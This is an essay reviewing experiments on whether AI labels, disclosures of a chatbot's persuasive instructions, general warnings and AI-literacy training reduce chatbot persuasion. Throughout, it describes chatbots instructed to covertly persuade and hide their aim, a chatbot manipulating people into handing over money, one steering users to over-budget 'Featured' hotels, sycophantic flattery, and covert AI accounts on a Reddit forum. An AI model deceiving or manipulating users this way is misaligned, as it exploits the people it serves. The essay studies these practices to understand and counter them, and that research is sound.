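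Labels have a clearer effect on pictures. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This reaction was reasonable, because a photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if someone actually took it there. An argument for paying college athletes, by contrast, depends on figures that are right or wrong regardless of who wrote them. Text that relies on experience is more like the photograph. If a chatbot writes that it spent twenty years as a nurse, readers who know it is an AI know the claim is false. Disclosing that the speaker is an AI should therefore protect people most against false testimony and least against lists of facts, which seem to be what makes current models persuasive.

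Some research that seems to show a penalty for AI measures only what people like, not what influences them. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) ranked comments by their source, placing human authors above AI and comments with no stated source last. By this measure, labeling AI text would make people like it more. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, similarly distinguish how much AI campaigning changes attitudes from whether people consider it legitimate. Disapproval could still protect people if it stops them from starting a conversation with a chatbot, but experiments that pay people to talk to one can't detect this effect.

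### When a label lowers people's guard

In studies that Tomaino (2026) describes in *From People to Prompts*, people who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than people who thought they were talking to a human. Participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's first answer, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was human.

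Tomaino traces this to a belief that arguing with a machine is pointless. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many explained that it can't really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed in advance. This counts against the idea that understanding protects people, because the first explanation closely resembles what Shanahan wanted users to remember. The engineer could reason that the bank's chatbot has no opinion to change, not bother arguing with it, and so never think of the objections that would have made her doubt its advice.

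Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports a similar result in politics. People who thought a message came from an AI were more receptive to the opposing side and more willing to find out more about its arguments. They also felt less hostile towards people who held those views. This openness is good if the message is sound, but it is equally useful to someone using a chatbot to mislead people.

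Ballot and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear difference in how much people argued back, though if anything the AI group did it slightly more. Few people care much about when they exercise, whereas vaccine sceptics debating COVID-19 have a position to defend. An AI label may therefore make people less resistant on trivial questions and more resistant on sensitive ones, and an average effect near zero could hide both reactions. This is still a guess, based on a handful of studies that differ in many other ways.

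### Persuasion that nobody discloses

A chatbot's operator can hide that the chatbot is an AI or that it is trying to persuade. Researchers at the University of Zurich hid both when they ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The moderators objected to what they called an unauthorized experiment, and the researchers stopped it. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the tactics the accounts used. Labeling the accounts as AI would at least have told forum users something they didn't know.

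People can know that they are talking to an AI without knowing that it is trying to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this kind of hidden persuasion over eight weeks rather than in the usual short survey. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

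The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The results do not show that hidden persuasion is harmless or that disclosure makes a chatbot more persuasive. People in all three groups were using a chatbot, so the experiment did not vary whether people were told they were talking to an AI. It varied whether the persuasion was open, but other things changed too. The covert chatbot could argue for the policy only when the topic came up, and someone who mostly asks for recipes and help with emails may rarely mention economic policy in eight weeks. The open conversation was about the policy from start to finish. It also came at the end, so any effect had less time to fade before the final questions.

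To isolate the effect of disclosure, researchers would have to hold the same conversation with everyone and tell only half of them what the chatbot was trying to do. *Just the Facts* (2026) includes such a comparison for conspiracy beliefs, and telling people that the chatbot would try to persuade them did not detectably change its effect on those beliefs. The much larger effect of the open conversation in the eight-week study was therefore probably due more to how much argument people heard than to their knowing that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

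Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a long political argument. That is a good point about politics, which many people rarely raise, but it is less reassuring about subjects that users bring up themselves. The engineer has gone to the bank's chatbot to discuss her business, and it can keep bringing up loans for as long as she stays.

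### What disclosure laws require

Lawmakers have mostly regulated whether people are told that a speaker is an AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably attentive person. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI generated it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

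California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. If a reasonable user could mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must clearly tell users that it is an AI. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours of continuous use that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

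The bank could comply with either rule without mentioning its instructions to promote loans. These rules protect users from persuasion only if users infer, from the fact that the speaker is an AI, that its replies may be slanted. That inference is the first premise of the popular argument, but the participants who thought a machine was too fixed in its views to be worth arguing with drew a different conclusion from the same fact.

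Rules requiring AI to be identified have other purposes, which these experiments don't undermine. People may want to know whether they are confiding in a person, and some readers may prefer human authors. Gallegos and colleagues make a similar point in favour of labels, even though the labels they tested did not reduce persuasion.

A notice can have a larger effect if it says the AI is biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic misconception they held. When a short message beforehand described the model as biased against the participant's party, persuasion fell by 28%, and participants argued back more. Because ChatGPT was correcting them, the warning left more of them with a false belief.

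## Knowing what the AI is trying to achieve

Intent disclosure means telling people what someone has instructed the AI to make them think or do. On the bank's website, the disclosure might read, "The bank has instructed this assistant to encourage borrowing." That gives the engineer a reason to ask what a loan would cost her if sales were slow.

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use this knowledge to cope with advertising and selling. A shopper with this knowledge may read "only two left in stock" as an attempt to hurry her, rather than just as information about supply. She may still buy the item, because coping with persuasion doesn't have to mean refusing it.

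People do not always use what they know about persuasion. *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of notes on consumer research, summarizes work by Campbell and Kirmani (2000) on when people infer a motive to persuade. This depends on how easily the idea comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. A disclosure of intent states the motive outright, so people do not need to infer it.

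### How a warning could produce resistance

A forewarning is a notice, given before a message, that the message will try to persuade. Psychologists have proposed two ways it could work. In one account, people who learn that someone means to challenge their view start defending it by thinking of reasons for their position and objections to the arguments, so they change their minds less. According to the other, reactance theory, people resent pressure on their freedom to think as they like, and could then reject the message without considering its subject.

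*Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled the experiments on forewarning. In the main comparison, everyone received a message that opposed their views, but only some had been warned. Negative numbers in the table mean that the warning reduced persuasion.

| Experiments | Number | Effect of the warning, d (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | −0.38 (−0.48 to −0.28) |
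| Topic affected participants directly | 6 | −0.92 (−1.22 to −0.63) |
| Topic mattered less to them | 6 | −0.01 (−0.25 to 0.23) |
| Unrelated task between warning and message | 3 | 0.20 (−0.11 to 0.50) |

The overall effect agrees with an earlier analysis by Benoit, who found a correlation of 0.18 across 12 studies, equivalent to a d of about 0.37. Warnings did not fully protect people from persuasion. In seven experiments, people who received both a warning and a message ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than people who received neither.

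The pattern favours the first account. A few minutes of puzzles or arithmetic removed the effect, which should not have happened if warned people were simply being stubborn. Warnings that announced an intention to persuade should also have produced the most reactance, but they worked about as well (−0.45) as warnings that gave only the topic and the position (−0.42). Resistance could be very strong when people had time to think. In two experiments that Petty and Cacioppo published in 1977, participants listed their thoughts between the warning and the message, and finished about 0.75 standard deviations further from the message's position than people who had heard nothing.

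The difference between important and unimportant topics is less certain than the table suggests. Two of the six experiments found effects of −2.31 and −2.70 on important topics, from groups of only 10 and 20 people. But the direction of the difference fits the rest of the evidence, since people think harder about matters that affect them, which would certainly include the engineer's own business.

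Warnings had the opposite effect before the message arrived. Across 20 experiments, people who expected to hear an opposing argument moved 0.37 standard deviations towards it. They moved furthest when they expected the speaker to be an expert, and they mostly moved back if the researchers cancelled the message. Wood and Quinn think people who expect to lose an argument concede early to avoid feeling gullible. This early agreement didn't outlast the message, but it shows that people may report a different attitude without hearing a new reason.

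### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared an AI label with an intent disclosure in the same experiment. They recruited 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July 2026, just before the European disclosure rule for chatbots took effect. Each participant rated one of 60 policies, discussed it with a chatbot and rated it again. The policies came from the earlier *Levers* experiments, mainly those on which chatbots had been most persuasive, so that there would be a persuasive effect that the label and disclosure could reduce.

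The chatbot ran on GPT-5.6. In every conversation it had the same instructions, which were to win support for the policy with facts, evidence and expert opinion, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Participants wrote two to six messages.

One group saw no disclosure. A second group saw a card for at least ten seconds. It said that their chat partner was an AI chatbot and not a person, and a banner then appeared above and below the chat. The third group's card also said that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion and to hide this aim, named the position it would argue for, and quoted the main part of its instructions. This group's banner read "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion".

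| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label, intent and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the policy (0–100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Said afterwards that their partner was an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Disagreed openly in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Felt deceived (1–7) | 1.78 | 1.74 | 2.02 |

The intent disclosure cut the shift roughly in half. People who saw it moved 6.83 points less than people who saw only the AI label (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26), after adjustment for initial attitudes. The statistical model estimated a reduction for all 60 policies, but it pulls each policy's estimate towards the average, which makes the estimates look more alike than they would in the raw data.

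Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested whether the AI label's effect was too small to matter, since a study may find no significant difference just because it has too few participants. They used an equivalence test, which requires researchers to decide in advance how large an effect would matter, and set the limit at 3.7 points. The method combines two tests, one to rule out a reduction of at least that size and one to rule out an increase of at least that size. Both succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3.7 and 3.7. The estimated effect was 0.06, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08, so they could rule out an effect of 3.7 points or more in either direction.

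A limit of 3.7 points is fairly loose, since it is 29% of the shift without a disclosure. The interval is more informative, and suggests that the label reduced persuasion by no more than about 2 points, or 16%.

The label probably made no difference because it told people what they already knew. Nearly everyone in the no-disclosure group realized they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of them remembered a label they had never seen. The experiment can't show how a label affects people who would otherwise mistake the AI for a person, although the label that Gallegos and colleagues put on short written messages made no difference either.

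### What the disclosure changed

The persuasion knowledge model predicts that people who learn about a persuader's aim will notice the persuasion more and argue back more. People who saw the instructions did both more than the label group. On a seven-point scale, they scored 0.71 higher on questions such as whether they had been aware, while chatting, that their partner was trying to persuade them, and 0.49 higher on arguing back in their heads. They also rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative but were not detectably angrier, which again fits deliberate scrutiny better than resentment.

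This doesn't establish that arguing back caused the resistance. The researchers asked about it after the final attitude question, so people who had not changed their minds might have inferred that they had argued back. The chat transcripts are better evidence, because participants wrote their messages before giving their final ratings. About twice as many people in the instructions group openly disagreed with the chatbot as in either of the other groups, but most people in the instructions group never used any of the phrases the researchers searched for.

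Many participants noticed the persuasion without being told about it. The average persuasion-knowledge score in the no-disclosure group was about 4.6 out of 7, above the middle of the scale. The disclosure must have added something to a vague sense that the chatbot was taking sides. It came before the first argument, was unambiguous, and stayed in view throughout in a banner. It also revealed that the chatbot was meant to hide its aim, which is itself a reason for distrust. Participants got all of these elements together, so the experiment can't show which ones mattered. If a company disclosed its purpose in a single line of small print, the effect might be much weaker.

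When asked at the end, 79.1% of the instructions group remembered the disclosure, while 1.4% of the label group thought they had seen one. If the disclosure affected only people who remembered it, its effect on them was about 8.6 points, which is the simple difference between the groups (6.66 points) divided by the difference in recall (0.777).

People who saw the instructions did not end their conversations sooner. They wrote an average of 3.4 messages, compared with 3.0 in the no-disclosure group. However, the study required at least two messages, whereas a voter who saw the same instructions on a campaign's website could close the window.

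Most of the claims they resisted were true. An automated procedure found 12,681 checkable claims in the conversations and rated 95.7% of them as accurate. The claims were selected to support one side, so people may still have been wise to hold back. But the experiment didn't measure where a well-informed person would have ended up, so it can't show whether people who moved 6 points judged the policy better than people who moved 13 or ignored good evidence because of its source.

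### A warning about language models in general

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that doesn't depend on knowing any particular chatbot's instructions. They told people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that the models make honest mistakes but "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information". They also warned that people can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasize one side of an issue.

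In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. Their final score combined their answers to four attitude questions with their choice of which charity should receive a $100 donation, one that opposes gentrification or one that favours denser, mixed-use building. A higher score meant closer agreement with the position the AI argued for. A warning lowered the score by 1.81 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 2.89).

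In the other experiment, 1,216 Americans each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Some saw the general warning, and others saw a specific warning that also included which side the chatbot had instructions to argue for. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.23 points (−0.04 to 6.51) and the specific warning by 3.50 points (0.06 to 6.93).

Orchinik and Rand combined the two experiments and estimated that the warnings cut attitude change by 48.1% (36.8% to 59.5%). Trust in generative AI fell 0.83 points more, out of 100, with a warning than without one, a difference that could easily have been chance (confidence interval from 2.35 points more to 0.69 points less). Orchinik and Rand infer that the warning protected people from this kind of persuasion without making them distrust AI altogether.

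That inference goes a little beyond the data. Every chatbot in the experiments was trying to change someone's mind, so the experiments didn't test whether people would still trust an honest or neutral one. Someone could report the same trust in AI as before and still dismiss good medical advice from the next chatbot she used. Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether warnings make people more discerning or just more sceptical.

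### How large the reduction was

The 48.1% figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because it depends heavily on the method of averaging. The average reduction was 2.06 points and the average attitude change without a warning was 8.42 points, which would make the reduction 24%. That is not a proper estimate either, because the two averages weight the experiments and topics differently.

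Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage reduction for each combination of experiment, topic or style of argument, and type of warning, then averaged the 32 results. Suppose a warned group moves 3 points and the unwarned group would normally move 5, a reduction of 40%. If the unwarned group moves 7 points by chance, the reduction looks like 57%. A larger movement in the unwarned group also makes the percentage look more precise, so that comparison gets more weight in the average. This can raise the combined figure.

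Another problem could instead make the chatbots look more persuasive than they were. They always argued against participants' starting views, except when those views were near the middle of the scale. If someone answers 85, part of that answer may reflect a passing mood or a slip of the slider, and she might answer 82 a few minutes later without any conversation. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The chatbot would have argued for a lower number, so the 3-point drop would look like persuasion.

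Orchinik and Rand point out that the warned and unwarned groups should drift by similar amounts, so the difference between them is still a fair estimate of the warning's effect. But the baseline for the percentage would be too large, so the warning may have prevented a larger share of the persuasion than the percentage suggests. If people moved 8 points and 3 of those were drift, real persuasion was 5 points. A warning that removed 2 points would then have prevented 40% of the persuasion, not 25%.

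Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment largely avoids the second problem. They assigned policies at random, regardless of people's views, and the average starting attitude was almost exactly 50, so drift towards the middle should have raised about as many answers as it lowered. Their estimate of roughly half is therefore the more reliable of the two, but it applies to a much more explicit disclosure and to policies chosen because people were easy to persuade about them.

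### Answering as the researchers seem to expect

A participant who reads that a chatbot is trying to change her opinion, and then has to give that opinion again, can guess what the researchers are studying. She may feel that a sensible person would not have moved much, and give a rating close to her first one. Psychologists call cues that suggest a study's purpose demand characteristics. They could make people seem to have resisted persuasion even though their views had changed.

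A group average can't rule out the possibility that some participants repeated their original answers regardless of what they now thought. If half of the instructions group had done this and the other half had moved 13 points, the average would have been 6.5, close to the 6.3 that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr observed. The older forewarning experiments make this concern more serious because people shifted their reported attitudes before hearing a message, then shifted back when they learned it wasn't coming. The same pressure could also inflate persuasion in the unwarned groups, where participants may have felt they ought to show some response to a long and polite argument.

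Two findings count against this explanation. People in the instructions group disagreed more during the conversation, when nobody was asking them for a rating. Participants who wanted to please the researchers might also have reported more anger or less trust in AI, but neither changed detectably. These findings aren't decisive, because participants could act wary in the chat as well as in the questionnaire.

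Choices with consequences would be better evidence. Orchinik and Rand's donation question was a good start, but it made up only a fifth of the housing score, and they report the warning's effect only on the combined score. Researchers could also ask for people's views weeks later, in a survey that seems unrelated to the chatbot. Participants who no longer connect the question with the warning have little reason to give the answer the warning suggested.

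A later survey would also show how long the protection lasts, which neither study measured. People might remember the chatbot's statistics but forget the warning that came with them, which would shrink the difference between the groups. But people who had thought of their own objections might remember those. Wood and Quinn expected resistance to last longer when warnings also urged people to think carefully about the subject. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that someone who sees the same banner in every chat may stop reading it.

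### Why a general warning may have been enough

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr attribute the protection in their experiment to disclosing a particular chatbot's intent. Orchinik and Rand found that people did about as well without that disclosure. The two experiments made different comparisons, which may explain the apparent conflict. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared their disclosure with an AI label and with no notice at all, but had no group that read a general warning. Such a warning might have produced much of the effect in their experiment too.

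The older research gives some reason to expect this, because warnings of intent, warnings of topic and position, and warnings of both reduced persuasion by similar amounts. Each was enough to alert people that their views would be challenged. Further details may add little in a political conversation, since anyone can see within a message or two which side the chatbot is arguing for.

In context, the general warning was also more specific than its wording. People read it just before talking to a chatbot in a study, so they could reasonably suppose that the researchers had shown it to them for a reason. The same words on a page that people see every day would not give them that hint. Companies already tell users that chatbots can make mistakes, and few users treat this as new information about the answer they are reading. The experiments show that a general warning can work when people read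 it immediately before a persuasive conversation, but not whether it works as background knowledge.

The specific warning may have worked better than the general one, but the experiment was too imprecise to show it. The difference between the two warnings was 0.27 points, and the reported test implies a margin of error of about 3 points either way, nearly as large as the effect of the general warning. More people also dropped out after being assigned to the specific warning (11.6%) than to no warning (7.9%), though leaving that group out hardly changed the combined result.

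If the general warning is enough, that gives some support to the idea that knowledge about language models protects people, since the warning isn't about any particular chatbot. But it explains very little about how the models work. Its one relevant fact is that someone can instruct a model to take a side, and it includes nothing about prediction, reward models or raters. A person could learn that fact without knowing what a language model is, much as people know that an estate agent works for the seller without knowing how the agency calculates its commission.

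The warning may have reminded people of the fact rather than taught it to them. The engineer already knows that the bank has probably given its chatbot hidden instructions, so a warning would only remind her. To tell teaching from reminding, researchers would have to find out what participants know before warning them. If the warning helped informed people as much as everyone else, their knowledge alone had not been protecting them.

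### Persuaders who choose what to disclose

In both experiments, the researchers wrote the disclosure and made sure it was true. A campaign or company has little reason to be as frank, because it would lose both influence and reputation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who saw the instructions considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, while the AI label had no such effect.

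The bank could tell the engineer, "This assistant will help you find the right finance for your business." That might be an accurate summary of the assistant's instructions, and it would probably reassure the engineer more than saying nothing would. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit. They suggest using the European Union's rules on political advertising as a model. Those rules require advertisers to identify political advertisements and name the sponsor, but they do not currently cover chatbots.

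A school or a public broadcaster can issue a general warning without the persuader's cooperation. But such a warning applies to honest chatbots as much as to dishonest ones, so it can also make people less likely to give up a misconception, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning did.

Neither kind of notice fits flattery very well. Someone at the bank wrote the instruction that makes its chatbot recommend borrowing, and a regulator could require the bank to publish it. But the chatbot may call the engineer's plan cautious without any instruction to praise people, in which case a truthful list of everything the bank had told it to do would not mention praise.

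## Knowing how the model was trained

Only knowledge of training can warn an engineer in advance that a model may flatter users when nobody instructed it to. Few researchers have taught people about training and then measured whether a chatbot influenced them less. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test. It introduces LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training.

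### Playing the part of a model

Players go through the three stages of training in order. In pretraining, they see an unfinished text and several possible next words with their probabilities, and choose the best one. A good choice lowers the loss, an on-screen number that measures how badly the model predicts its training text. Later tasks in this stage use a gender stereotype and a manipulative film dialogue to show that a model also learns from the worst parts of that text.

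In the fine-tuning part of the game, players see an example answer and pick the response that imitates it most closely. One example suggests that people once considered New York the capital of the United States. When the next question asks for the capital, the game counts "New York" as correct, so players score higher by repeating an error in the data. In another task, they imitate a persuasive message about losing weight.

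The last stage is training on human feedback. A reward model ranks two responses, and players choose the higher-ranked one. They learn to refuse a harmful request, and they see how a model can become more likely to use emotional appeals and messages tailored to the user.

Fan and colleagues randomly assigned Americans to play LLMimic or watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI, and analysed results from 274 of them. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots, with only imaginary money at stake. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children from a sum of $100. The second had instructions to manipulate people into handing over the $100 for no stated cause, though the researchers had told them to be careful with it. The third helped people book a New York hotel on a budget of $200 a night. It steered them towards hotels labelled "Featured" and had instructions to encourage them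 to pay extra if the featured hotel was over budget.

The table shows how many people did what the chatbot wanted.

| Chatbot's aim | After the history video | After LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Donation to charity | 75.9% of 54 | 69.2% of 52 |
| Money for no cause | 32.4% of 34 | 26.2% of 42 |
| Booking a featured hotel | 60.0% of 45 | 44.7% of 47 |
| All three | 59.4% of 133 | 48.2% of 141 |

Fan and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.99, p = .045), after adjusting for the scenario and people's backgrounds. Odds are the number of people who complied divided by the number who did not. The odds were 79/54, or 1.46, in the video group and 68/73, or 0.93, in the LLMimic group. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.64 before adjustment. The share of people who complied was 11 percentage points lower in the LLMimic group, a drop of about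 a fifth rather than 42%.

That result is only just statistically significant. The effect was not significant in any single scenario, and the unadjusted 11-point difference has a confidence interval from about −1 to 23. The effect was in the same direction in all three scenarios, which is mildly reassuring, but its true size could be anything from negligible to large.

Fewer people donated to the charity after the tutorial, so it may also have made them less willing to give to a good cause. But those who did donate gave more, and the average across everyone in that scenario hardly changed ($47 after the video and $50 after LLMimic). The average payment to the manipulative chatbot fell from $20 to $11, which suggests that the tutorial made people more discerning, but the evidence is weak because only 11 people in each group paid the chatbot anything.

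### Why LLMimic may have worked

If people resisted because they had learned how models work, those who learned more should have resisted more. Fan and colleagues tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable. The LLMimic tutorial raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy to 55.2 on a scale from 10 to 70, compared with 51.4 in the video group. In standardized units, the path from the tutorial to AI literacy was 0.271, but the path from AI literacy to compliance was only −0.036. The effect through AI literacy is the product of the two, −0.010, which is about 7% of the tutorial's total effect of −0.138 and could easily be due to chance. Trust in AI didn't explain the tutorial's effect either, because it fell by similar amounts in both groups.

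The knowledge may still have been useful. The AI literacy score records people's ratings of their own knowledge, and people can overestimate how well they could explain the way developers train a model. LLMimic players rated their ability to explain training 1.1 points out of 7 higher than the video group did, but they rated their ability to notice or prevent AI influence barely any higher. A test of what they understood might have predicted their resistance better.

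A bigger problem with crediting knowledge of training is that four of the tutorial's nine tasks deal with manipulation or persuasion. Players had therefore just seen examples of emotional and personalized appeals when they met a chatbot that might use them. Any protection could have come from knowing these tactics, and the lessons on next-word prediction and reward models may have added nothing. It could also have come from a simple reminder to be careful, since the short warning Orchinik and Rand tested reduced persuasion without explaining training.

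The comparison with a video adds further uncertainty. Playing a game may leave people more alert than watching a video, whatever the subject. But both groups then took the same short quiz, which included the statement that language models can personalize persuasive messages. The video group therefore also read a mild warning shortly before using the chatbot, which may have made the tutorial look less effective than it was. Fan and colleagues call for a more closely matched comparison.

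Prior knowledge of AI did not clearly protect participants. They had rated their expertise on a seven-step scale, from having only heard of AI to being a researcher. Each step up multiplied the odds of complying by 0.85, with a confidence interval from 0.61 to 1.16, so the data are consistent with both considerable protection and a slight disadvantage. Only two of the 274 participants were professional AI engineers or researchers, so the result is very weak evidence about experts. People who often negotiated, sold or promoted things at work were more likely to comply.

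The engineer from the bank example already knows everything LLMimic covers about prediction and reward models. If she played it and became harder to persuade, the most likely reason would be the four tasks on persuasion.

### Resisting persuasion and catching mistakes

Most other experiments that taught people about language models have tested whether they notice wrong answers, which is a different skill from resisting persuasion. A user can catch a chatbot's arithmetic mistake by checking the sum, but checking helps much less against one-sided advice in which every statement is true.

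Researchers distinguish over-reliance (accepting an AI's wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting its right advice). They need to measure both, because a lesson that made people reject all advice would eliminate over-reliance but leave them worse off if the AI was usually right.

Early results with short texts were encouraging. Chiang and Yin found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong advice after reading that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Puppart and Aru describe both studies in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), but point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may not trust in the same way as a chatbot.

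Puppart and Aru therefore wrote a text about ChatGPT itself. In October 2024, 36 Estonian students in their final year of school read either a short or a long version. The short version described what ChatGPT can do and listed its strengths. The long version also explained next-word prediction, with the example "The dog is ___", and covered how to write prompts, what ChatGPT gets wrong and how to check its answers. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the long version and 0.9 minutes on the short one.

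They then worked through eight maths puzzles designed for younger pupils. Each came with an answer from ChatGPT, and the students decided whether to use it. Four of the answers were wrong, and some contained obvious errors. In one, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still accepted its conclusion.

| | Short text (17 students) | Long text (19 students) | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
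|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 55.9% | 48.7% | −7.2 (−27 to 13) |
| Rejected right answers | 19.1% | 36.8% | 17.7 (2 to 33) |

The confidence intervals are calculated from the averages and standard deviations that Puppart and Aru report. With a sample of 36, the first interval is so wide that the long text may have cut over-reliance by half or increased it by 13 points. Groups this small give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a reduction only if it is at least about 28 points. Puppart and Aru suggest that a larger study would probably not find a large effect, but their data don't rule one out.

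The study does show that considerable over-reliance can remain after such a lesson. Minutes after reading that ChatGPT makes mistakes with great confidence, students accepted about half of its wrong answers (confidence interval 37% to 60%). The increase in rejected right answers is statistically significant, but its size is doubtful, because significant results from very small studies tend to exaggerate the true effect.

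Doubting ChatGPT was of little use to students who couldn't solve the puzzle themselves. Across both groups, students rejected 69 wrong answers and then chose from the four remaining options. They chose correctly 22 times, or 32%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Some researchers worry that teaching people how models work could backfire by giving them a false sense of understanding. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* cites Puppart and Aru as evidence that this makes people rely on AI more, although the students in that study who read the long text used ChatGPT's answers less often than the others did. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) offers better evidence for the worry. In that study, people who rated their own AI literacy higher trusted a chatbot's competence less but relied on it more, though this correlation can't show that their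 knowledge was the cause.

A much larger experiment found a similar trade-off between the two kinds of error. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) asked 400 people to answer difficult logic questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. They tried three changes to the advice, such as adding a reminder to verify it or highlighting the words the model was least certain of. These reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people use less of the advice overall, including good advice. Only the reminder improved people's decisions about when to follow the model, and only on the logic questions.

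### Lessons that include practice

Pupils in France got better results from a lesson that combined explanation with practice. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for 13- to 15-year-olds. It covered how language models generate text, why their answers can be wrong and why a fluent answer still needs checking. The pupils then predicted whether a given prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if needed.

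Two days later, 76 workshop pupils and 40 who had not attended worked on six science problems with the help of a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of these prompts left out information that the chatbot needed. Workshop pupils accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. Their judgements of whether the chatbot had answered correctly also depended more, appropriately, on whether the prompt was complete. Their final answers scored slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3.

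The workshop pupils were not clearly better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones, but they differed more clearly from other pupils in what they did next. This suggests that the practice helped them act on doubts that other pupils may have had too. Reading about how a model works doesn't give people this practice.

The study wasn't randomized, however. Whole classes attended the workshop or missed it depending on their timetables, so one group may have been better at science to begin with. The main analysis also didn't allow for pupils in the same class resembling each other, which makes the results look more precise than they are. And because everyone in the workshop got both the explanation and the practice, the results can't show whether the pupils needed the explanation.

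Clerc and colleagues also asked pupils about their attitudes to AI, including whether they knew ChatGPT's limits. Pupils' performance on the science problems was almost uncorrelated with these answers (0.01) and with their answers to a questionnaire about how aware they were of their own thinking (0.04). Self-ratings also didn't explain the effect of LLMimic, so surveys that ask people how well they understand AI are a poor guide to how well they will handle it.

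None of the pupils faced a chatbot instructed to flatter them. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) came closer to testing this, with 60 adults who had little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final ranking. They did this twice before a lesson and twice after it. In the lesson, everyone watched a video that covered sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing prompts, while the other learned to leave their own assumptions out of their prompts and to ask for criticism and evidence.

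After the second kind of lesson, GPT-4o was less likely to copy a user's mistaken choice into the same place in its own ranking (odds ratio 0.26, confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). But it still included users' mistaken choices about as often as before, and the users' final rankings did not improve. On a related measure, this group started with more copying than the other group, so regression to the mean may explain some of the apparent improvement.

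Even so, the experiment suggests a way to use knowledge about models without having to spot flattery and correct for it. A user who knows that a model tends to adopt her assumptions can keep them to herself. Before mentioning her own figure of 5%, the engineer could ask what share of farms usually try a new service in its first year. The chatbot would then have no figure of hers to agree with, though its answer might still be wrong.

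### Learning when not to ask

A lesson may also protect people by discouraging them from starting certain conversations with a model. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 592 Australians who had used ChatGPT but had no university education. Participants watched a nearly four-minute animation about using ChatGPT for health questions, looked at images with the same content, or saw an unrelated guide to healthy eating. They then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try).

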